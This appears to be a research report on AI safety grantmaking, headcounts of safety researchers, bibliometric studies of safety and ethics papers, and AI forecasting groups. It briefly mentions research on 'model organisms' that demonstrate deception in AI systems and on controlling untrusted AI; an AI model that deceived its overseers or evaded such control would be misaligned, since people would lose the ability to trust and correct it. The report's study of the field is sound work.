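In 2025, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from one panel of three evaluators. A larger panel of six contributed $46,000, and the Synthetic Mean contributed nothing. The Synthetic Mean did contribute $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which suggests that many evaluators moderately liked FAR.AI. A funder that required broad agreement would probably have funded FAR.AI well and given MIRI much less.

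Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their views. If Ben pretended that each $100,000 for the forecasting group was worth only 5 points, he would spend his second turn on the policy school. Ana would then pay for the forecasting group's first $100,000, and with equal weights each applicant would end up with $200,000. Ben would get the same result as if the funder had doubled his weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has evaluated for SFF four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators can game the process a little, but not without being obvious, and that SFF shuts out people who try. This is plausible in a small group whose members discuss their scores, but such a ban would be harder to enforce among many evaluators who never meet.

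### SFF's 2026 round

SFF divided its main 2026 round into three tracks. The Freedom Track was for work on preventing concentrations of authority, the Fairness Track for uses of AI that help disempowered people, and the Main Track for anything that serves humanity's survival and flourishing. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but by mid-October it was recommending $63.13 million for 114 organisations, of which Tallinn would pay $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

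| Source of recommendation | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

Most of the overrun came from Moskovitz's money, since SFF's rules for applicants had named Tallinn as the only funder. But Tallinn's share alone exceeded the top of the estimate. According to SFF's announcements, every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate, so applicants can reasonably treat the estimates as conservative. Mowshowitz thought the applications were much better in 2026 and would have been happy for his choices to get far more money than the round had.

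Evaluators in every track can recommend any eligible application, so the Freedom Track's $31.22 million was not reserved for projects about freedom. In 2025, the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The track totals mostly show how much the funders relied on particular evaluators. SFF planned to have six people on the Main Track and three on the Freedom Track, so in 2026 the smaller group probably directed more than twice as much money as the larger one.

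Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) organises the process for SFF. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, wrote in a September 2026 update quoted by Manifund that this round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC did not go ahead with some of the grants Evaluators had recommended.

SFC can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It doesn't want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. It asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC first told Speculators and Recommenders that this panel could approve or veto grants, when it could only give advice. SFC blames the mistake on internal confusion about the panel's role,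 and Ashkie takes responsibility.

This power to refuse grants conflicts with the idea that one excited evaluator should be enough, but there is a good argument for it. The most enthusiastic person in a group may be the one who has underestimated a project's risks, so a process that follows enthusiasm will sometimes select harmful projects, and someone has to be able to stop them. The panel is a less convincing safeguard, because SFC chose its members from organisations it had already funded or worked with. Three of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were on SFF's list of recommended grants in 2025, so they may be reviewing competitors for the same money. SFC tells evaluators how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only its own staff and the funders see who gave which opinion.

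The evaluators also had too much to read. Mowshowitz says they had over 200 applications even after the Speculators had filtered them, and that SFF expects about 30 hours of work, which allows about nine minutes per application and no time for meetings. He spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before. This time pressure gives organisations the evaluators already know a big advantage over newcomers with unfamiliar questions.

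In the post *SFF is very suboptimal*, another evaluator from the 2026 round called the process slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators, but thought the funding decisions were moderately good. The evaluator guessed that they achieved over half the value a better system could have produced with the same budget. Neither evaluator measured what the grants achieved, so these are informed opinions.

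### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's software, launched a rival platform in July 2026. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) keeps the core of the S-process but removes several of SFF's rules. Projects don't need a Speculation Grant first, there are no tracks, and evaluators can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their expertise.

Each evaluator ranks the projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only donor, called a "funding order". A funder can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if one is giving away $10 million and the other $5 million, they would pay $100,000 and $50,000 of a $150,000 grant. If only the larger funder wants to give the project more than that, it pays the rest.

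Habryka also dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges, which are promises to pay if other donors contribute too. In 2025 SFF's algorithm boosted applicants who accepted part of their money as matching pledges, which made up about $9.7 million of SFF's recommendations. The boost rewards organisations that can attract other donors and may make them less dependent on Tallinn. A commenter on Habryka's post, who had been through the process with a matching pledge, pointed out that many of the outside donations would have happened anyway. Lightcone's evaluators judge for themselves whether a match makes a grant better value.

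No funder or evaluator on Lightcone can block another funder's grant. Habryka can refuse to send money through Lightcone's own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the project directly. The disadvantage is that nobody has the job, as SFC does, of stopping a grant that most participants consider harmful. Participants can only argue against it.

Lightcone pays its evaluators 2 percent of the money they direct. If funders distributed the whole $45 million expected in the first round on evaluators' advice and paid the full fee, it would total $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators. The real figure will be lower because large funders get discounts and Lightcone waived the fee for at least one fund. This arrangement gives evaluators a reason to earn funders' trust. But an evaluator who advises a funder to keep most of its money because the applications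 are weak earns less, even if the advice is good.

Lightcone's staff can't reject applications, but they give each one several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators read it. Evaluators don't have to follow these ratings, though there are so many applications that some evaluators will probably use them to decide what to read. The staff's taste could therefore influence which unfamiliar projects get attention.

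### Regrantors, rapid grants and private advice

Manifund's regrantors can spend their budgets without waiting for an annual round. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of $42,000. One of its programmes, the Falcon Fund, mainly offers grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. As with SFF's Speculators, a project needs only one regrantor to like it, but Manifund's proposals are public. This lets outsiders spot errors and see what people want to work on, though it is less suitable for research whose details could help an attacker.

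BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000, the application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. It has made 1,181 of them, averaging about $3,000. That might pay for a few months of access to commercial models or a trip to a conference, so a beginner can try an idea before anyone has to decide whether to fund a salary for it. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, average about $59,000, and decisions take 12 days. Its Seed Grants help new organisations start, and BlueDot can introduce the recipients to Coefficient and Longview, which could lead to much larger grants.

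At Longview Philanthropy, the donor has the final say. Longview offers private funds to people giving over $100,000. It sends these donors reports on the funds but doesn't publish them, which it says lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Researchers usually can't apply; Longview's staff look for projects themselves and occasionally publish a call for proposals. Its public fund, which is now closing, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

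A fund manager's view of which questions matter can determine what a field studies, even when little about the selection process is public. In a discussion of Longview's fund for "digital sentience" (the possibility that AI systems have feelings or experiences), one critic worried that broad field-building would recruit people to ask whether today's systems are conscious. The critic wanted researchers to start from the long-term future and work backwards to what would improve it. The fund's manager replied that he had the same goal but thought wider empirical and philosophical research was one of the best ways to reach it. Applicants with opposite research plans could therefore both appeal to the fund's purpose, and the manager would choose between them according to his own view.

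| Funder | Time to a decision | Grant size | What the public can see | Who can stop a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Up to three months for its field-building calls | $12,000 to $160 million | Most grants, sometimes late | The grantmaker, the person who signs off or the body that pays |
| SFF | Six to eight months for a full round | About $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 | Recommendations, with each track's share | The funders and SFC |
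| Lightcone Commons | About two months in the first round, later perhaps two to three weeks | $275,000 in one known case | No results list by 1 November 2026 | Each funder, for its own money only |
| Manifund | Often days | Up to $500,000 | Proposals and grants | Each regrantor, for their own budget only |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Five days on average | Up to $20,000 | Running totals and a partial list | BlueDot |
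| Longview | Days for urgent grants from its public fund | Depends on the donor | Very little about its private funds | The donor |

The faster funders mostly make smaller grants, which makes sense because a bad $3,000 grant does little damage, but Coefficient has started approving some very large grants quickly. SFF and Lightcone use small, fast grants to support projects waiting for a full round. On Lightcone, invited "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately, and if the project later wins money in the round, that money first repays the grantor's budget.

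### People who evaluate for several funders

Several of the people making these decisions work for more than one funder. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and for Lightcone's first round. Caleb Parikh, another Lightcone evaluator, is managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and headed the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which put money into that round. Lowe Lundin, also a Lightcone evaluator, heads the Transformative AI Fund and previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, according to EA Funds (2026). Marcus Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund and was a reviewer for Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

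Applications can pass from one funder to another. Lightcone imported recent ones from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. This saves applicants from writing the same proposal again, but the second funder may send the project to someone who has already turned it down.

Habryka argues that most wealthy people are bad at giving money away and that their foundations rarely attract the best evaluators. Sharing evaluators gives a new donor access to people who already know the field, remember what happened to earlier projects, and can recognise an applicant who exaggerates. If each funder insisted on its own experts, some would have to hire people who know much less.

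Relying on the same evaluators makes funders more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five funders each have a 30 percent chance of recognising a good but unusual project. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five follow the same evaluator, it is still 30 percent. Real funders fall somewhere in between, because most of these evaluators are only one of several sources of advice. An applicant with six possible funders may therefore have fewer than six independent chances.

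Many evaluators also have a direct interest in the field's funding. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was on SFF's 2025 list for $1,311,000. Ryan Kidd, who reviewed for grantmaking.ai, runs the training programme MATS, which was on the same list for $289,000. Soares sat on SFF's Main Track panel in the year that nearly all of MIRI's grant came from the Freedom Track, so his panel was not the main source. Evaluators who never score their own organisation can still favour the research questions it works on.

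Mowshowitz worries that evaluating for more funders could distort what people tell him, since anyone he talks to may want a grant. He says this hasn't happened in his work for SFF, and he has become less worried, but he is watching for it at Lightcone. He may have trouble noticing it, because successful flattery seems like ordinary conversation. Lightcone lets donors bring their own evaluators, which would help with this problem and with shared mistakes, unless the donors all choose people from the same small group.

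## Counts of people and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public headcount, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from McAleese's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. Studies of publications cover many more people. The largest found 20,690 authors, but it uses a much wider definition of safety and also includes AI ethics.

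### How McAleese counted people

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He also used data from Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research. He told a commenter that each final figure was "an intuitive guess" based on this information.

The table adds up his lists by research area, leaving out three technical groups that he marks as closed.

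| Area | FTE | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind, Apart Research |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI |
| Other technical areas | 110 | David Krueger's research group |
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office, GovAI |
| Non-technical research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSET |
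| Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI, The Future Society |
| Other non-technical work | 26 | Epoch AI |

The "miscellaneous" category is mostly experimental research that covers several topics, such as supervising advanced systems and defending models against jailbreaks. McAleese names language model safety as one of the three largest technical areas by both organisations and staff. It has more organisations than evaluations do, but fewer people. Half of the evaluations staff work at the UK institute. Only 8 people still work on agent foundations, the mathematical research MIRI once concentrated on. MIRI appears twice, as a technical group that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that started the same year.

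The lists are a poor measure of the size of AI forecasting. Epoch AI is the only organisation labelled as AI forecasting, with 25 FTE across the two lists. McAleese classes the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios, as advocacy and leaves out Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Several readers corrected figures for organisations they knew. A member of CHAI, the Berkeley centre, estimated that it had 18 technical FTE, not the 10 listed. The same reader said that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety without calling it that. McAleese agreed that he was counting staff at AI safety organisations and using them as a proxy for the field. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from transformative AI. The list therefore overcounts in some places and undercounts in others, although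 the CHAI member expected the omissions to matter more.

### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply these annual growth rates:

technical: (600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26 percent

non-technical: (500 ÷ 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 71 percent

The curves he fitted to 2010 to 2025 give only 21 percent and about 30 percent. They cover a longer period, but also start from higher numbers because he revised his figures for earlier years.

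In his 2022 estimate, McAleese assumed that each organisation began with about one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed instead that each organisation had had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025. He therefore counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. He also added organisations he had missed. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the new model. McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

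Applying the new method to 2022 gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTE.

| Calculation | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates made in 2022 and 2025 | 300 to 600 (26 percent a year) | 100 to 500 (71 percent) |
| Curves fitted to 2010–2025 | 21 percent a year | About 30 percent |
| 2025 lists applied to 2022 and 2025 | 386 to 604 (16 percent a year) | 294 to 489 (18 percent) |

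The 2025 list of the non-technical field has 389 more people than the 2022 estimate. An upward revision of the 2022 figure accounts for 194 of them, and the other 195 work at organisations that started later, including 50 at the European AI Office. The scope also seems to have widened. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as reducing existential risk, but the 2025 list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study AI's present effects on society.

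The new method misses growth within organisations. McAleese counted 4 non-technical staff at Epoch in 2022. His list now has 20, and the method uses 20 for 2022 as well. The technical field therefore probably grew 16 to 26 percent a year. The range for the non-technical field, 18 to 71 percent, is too wide to be of much use. The number of researchers using the "AI governance" label on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, but some may have already been studying the subject before they adopted the label.

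Another problem with the 30 percent figure is that it comes from a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage growth rate. The figure is close to the average annual growth from 10 people in 2010 to 489 in 2025, but all 10 are DeepMind's 2025 governance staff, whom the method wrongly counts in 2010.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to earlier years were all upward. The commenter argued that if he keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, the true 2025 figure could be 50 to 100 percent higher than his count, which would put the field at 1,650 to 2,200 FTE. But part of the upward revision came from the new assumption about past staff, and that part doesn't indicate how many people he is missing now.

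### Partial counts from 2026

The counts from 2026 cover only parts of the field. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to supply safety headcounts for Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson therefore asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

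McAleese lists 105 people at the first three companies and omits xAI. He counts 40 at Anthropic, while Glass.ai counts 119. The counts are only six months apart, so the gap probably comes mostly from different definitions. Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows, people who report software flaws for rewards, and people trying to prevent chatbots from damaging users' mental health. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's total would raise his count of the whole field to about 1,360.

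OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the Glass.ai estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said it spreads safety work across its key teams. This is a reasonable objection to counting job titles, but outsiders cannot check how much time those teams spend on safety.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller field. In June 2026 two safety researchers posted *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* after meeting someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work", in which the commenter included research on supervision, interpretability and how models generalise. The researchers later added a note calling their original title unnecessarily provocative and saying that much other safety work aims at the same goal indirectly.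 McAleese might count someone working on control as a safety researcher, for example, though the two researchers might not count that person as an alignment researcher.

### Training programmes and where their fellows go

Fellowships are the usual way for researchers to enter the field, and they connect its organisations. In MATS, fellows do a project with an experienced researcher, who may work at a company or another nonprofit. They can then apply for jobs with a reference from someone employers already know. MATS cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100. One observer recalls that the summer 2022 cohort had about 31.

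MATS reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded organisations in the field. Programmes collect these figures themselves and have a strong reason to present them well, since they need grants and applicants. MATS is unusually prestigious, so shorter or remote programmes may place a smaller share of their participants.

Even an accurate placement rate would not show how much difference a programme makes. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and the people they select might have found safety jobs without the fellowship. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Programmes already have both lists, but they would need to find out what the rejected applicants did next.

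The number of fellows is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of technical staff. Estimates from spring 2026 suggest that technical research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times that count. If 80 percent of 2,000 graduates found full-time technical jobs, the field would gain 1,600 people. Some people probably complete several fellowships, and others return to their degrees or join groups that McAleese missed. The average placement rate could also be far below that of MATS.

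Policy programmes are smaller. About 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work and, at a rough guess, produce several hundred graduates a year. Some fellowships left places empty, perhaps because too few applicants met their requirements. Few programmes exist for operations staff, although organisations find senior operations jobs particularly hard to fill. Applicants without research skills may therefore have to rely more on personal connections.

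Programmes produce mostly junior researchers, and there are not enough senior ones to supervise them, so hiring managers look for people who can work independently from the start. Some newer programmes are for experienced people instead. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website, recently added an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

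### Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to study who works with whom, which staff counts cannot show. They began with 102,329 papers and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A test on labelled examples showed that the keywords let through many unrelated papers, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts, which reduced the set to 6,442.

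Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. The study reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is just the share of decisions they agreed on (111 ÷ 120). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so the true value would be lower. The filter still seems to have worked well on the papers it received.

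Roytburg and Miller score each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They label a paper "pure safety" if it scores 1, "pure ethics" if it scores 0, and "mixed" for any score in between. They count 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They label authors in the same way, using the combined scores of each author's papers.

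They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

Suppose a small network has ten links. Five join two safety authors, three join two ethics authors, and two join a safety author to an ethics author. Overall homophily is

(5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 80 percent.

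The share of links that stay within the group is 71 percent for safety authors, or 5 ÷ (5 + 2), and 60 percent for ethics authors, or 3 ÷ (3 + 2). Both are below the overall figure because the two links between the groups count in each group's total but only once in the whole network's.

Safety and ethics researchers tend to write with people in their own field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author links were within a field, a measure they call homophily. Homophily was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. If authors chose collaborators regardless of field, the overall figure would be about 51 percent, given the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors.

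The 83.1 percent figure probably leaves out about half of the authors. Of the network's 4,564 authors, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328 are mixed. The three homophily figures are exactly consistent if the calculation has only two groups, as in the ten-link example. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have ignored links to mixed authors or assigned these authors to one side. They describe the result as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics, which suggests that they ignored the links.

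This matters because mixed authors are the people most likely to connect the fields. If one of them joined the ten-link network and wrote a paper with every other author, homophily would still be 80 percent, even though every safety author would be within two steps of every ethics author. But a single stray keyword can make someone count as mixed, so many of these 2,328 people may not work in both fields.

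Roytburg and Miller also claim in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their results table supports a claim about authors instead. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 percent of these chains passed through the 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators, about 230 people.

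They conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5 percent still carried 86.4 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, and it has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

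Their figures on distance also show a weaker separation than homophily does. 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety author than of another ethics author.

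The results also depend on the keywords. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", which appear in plenty of research on ordinary products. The ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a paper on regulating dangerous models could count as ethics even if its authors worked at GovAI and worried mainly about catastrophe. The study excludes preprints, journal articles and forum posts, where much long-term safety research appears, and it covers almost none of the AI forecasting literature. Its safety authors are therefore a very different group from the people on McAleese's lists.

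### Comparing what the papers discuss

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of papers instead of their authors' connections. Its 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and from 35 prominent laboratories and individuals. The safety set includes preprints, which makes it a better sample of long-term safety research, but it favours researchers who are already well known.

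Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the language model GPT-6 Luna to score each paper on two scales from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it combines ideas from both. They treated scores below 3 as low, which divided the papers into four groups.

| Engagement | Integration | Name of group | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
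| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4 percent |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |

About 40 percent of safety papers and 25 percent of ethics papers mention the other field, but usually only in passing. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, although fewer than 2 percent do. Most papers that don't engage with the other field are probably about unrelated topics. A paper on making a model robust to unusual images, for example, has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics.

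The exact shares are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was fairly weak, with kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check. Even with large errors, disengagement would probably still be by far the biggest group.

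AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and how to give AI systems suitable values, but they often approach these subjects differently. Ethics researchers tend to see governance as a way of holding someone responsible for harm, while safety researchers are more concerned with whether systems stay reliable and hard to misuse. Only the ethics papers discussed racial disparities or facial recognition in any depth, and only the safety papers covered catastrophic risk or the analysis of circuits inside neural networks.

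In the three small groups, about three-quarters of the papers from each field questioned what safety evaluations can establish, so evaluations look like a promising subject for joint work. No papers in the critical bridging or radical confrontation groups dealt with technical robustness, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Researchers seem to cross between the fields mainly to discuss values and policy.

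### What companies published, and who paid for the rest

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers released by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best. They wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating safety research at the largest AI companies.

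Of the papers, 39 percent were on improving how models learn from human feedback, 24 percent on interpretability, 13 percent on robustness and 11 percent on safety evaluations. One paper was on "model organisms", small demonstrations of deception or other dangerous behaviour. None were on the safety of many interacting AI systems or on controlling untrusted AI, the approach that Redwood Research has developed outside the companies.

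Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. Human feedback makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers, so companies have good reasons to pay for it. The researchers expected companies to have much weaker incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and ways to design systems that are safe from the start, and thought this work might progress slowly without outside money.

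Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind offered grants for multi-agent safety in 2026, but no evidence shows that this study influenced them. Multi-agent safety was also rare in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's three small groups, where only six papers discussed it. The figures from 2024 are too old to describe what companies do now. They also exclude unpublished research, and companies may keep some safety work secret to protect a commercial advantage or avoid helping attackers.

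None of these studies links papers to their funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put funding outside their scope, though they ask whether some kinds of funding encourage confrontation. Researchers could begin to investigate this by extracting acknowledgements from the full texts of papers and matching them with funders' grant lists. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper, for example, Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, thanks a Schmidt Sciences programme and gives the grant number.

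The matching would work best for grants to specific projects. SFF's general-support grants would be harder to match, because they may have helped pay for everything a grantee published or only for work that never became a paper. To find out whether funders changed what people studied, a researcher would also need to compare grantees' papers from before and after the grant with those of similar rejected applicants.

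## Forecasts checked against outcomes: the AI forecasting groups

Forecasts are easier to check than most of the field's work, because anyone can compare a dated prediction with what happened. Six groups supply many of the AI forecasts and measurements that funders and safety researchers use: AI Impacts, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project. So far, experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Few predictions about human-level or transformative AI have reached their target dates.

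### How the six groups work

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. It asks them when AI will outperform humans at every task, averages their answers into one probability curve, and reports the year when the curve reaches 50 percent. These researchers know the technology well, but most have no track record as forecasters.

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability or a date and revise it as news comes in. The site combines the entries, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores everybody once the answer is known. In one of its tournaments, described in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the makers of forecasting software competed for $50,000 on 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten experienced Metaculus forecasters answered 99 of the questions for comparison and beat the software.

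The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded FRI, is known for his research on "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions about world events. FRI asks superforecasters and subject experts the same questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade each other. Its current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants explain their answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations.

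Epoch AI collects data on computing power, spending and benchmark scores, and publishes the trends. Its staff also build models that use such trends to forecast when AI developments will happen.

METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Skilled people first do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

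P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 50 percent chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. The horizon is a measurement, but people make forecasts by extending its trend.

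The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, where most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful by June 2027. The project's researchers also enter their own assumptions into its quantitative model and publish the resulting dates. One of them, Eli Lifland, thinks deep work of this kind is more valuable for the new ways of thinking about AI it offers than for its numbers.

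The groups also work together. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), FRI helped survey 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. With so few people, the survey was more useful for finding where they disagreed than for estimating what experts in general believe.

The table lists some of each group's funding. The rough totals for Metaculus and FRI come from *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a critical post by Marcus, who added up grants in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets.

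| Group | Some known funding |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round |
| Metaculus | Millions of dollars a year, including $750,000 that SFF recommended in 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions of dollars in total |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving |
| METR | About $17 million through the Audacious Project |
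| AI Futures Project | At least $1.5 million that SFF recommended in 2025 |

### Open Philanthropy's own timelines reports

Before most of these groups were large, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their own forecasts. In her 2020 "Biological Anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra guessed how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and also used other biological quantities, such as the computation involved in a human childhood or in all of evolution. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and how much companies would be willing to spend, and forecast the year when a company could afford the training run. Her median was 2052, but two years later she moved her personal median to about 2040.

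Her colleagues took other approaches. Joseph Carlsmith studied the brain's computation in more detail, and Tom Davidson asked what date someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had been trying.

Epoch later built a similar model, the "Direct Approach", which uses scaling laws instead of biology to estimate the computing needed. Scaling laws are the measured relationships between a model's size, training and performance. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch's default settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 percent chance of it by 2050. These settings extrapolate from past trends, and Epoch's staff do not present the result as their overall view. The two models have much the same structure, but their medians are 16 years apart, partly because Epoch had newer data.

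The reports had a more visible influence on Open Philanthropy's strategy than on its individual grants. In 2021 Karnofsky used them to argue that transformative AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50 percent chance by 2060. But he had already made AI a priority in 2016, because he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance it would arrive within 20 years, which also means by 2036. The reports later gave this judgement much better support.

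### How the dates moved

In AI Impacts's 2016 survey, the median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task was about 2061. The median was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The change was larger on Metaculus, where forecasters in 2020 expected the first general AI system in roughly 50 years. By 2025, their median was in the early 2030s.

A median that moves this far suggests that the earlier forecasts left out something important, but it doesn't prove that the later ones are right. Forecasters can overreact to impressive products such as ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. The people answering also change, and Metaculus users choose their questions, so those who expect AGI soon may be more likely to forecast its date.

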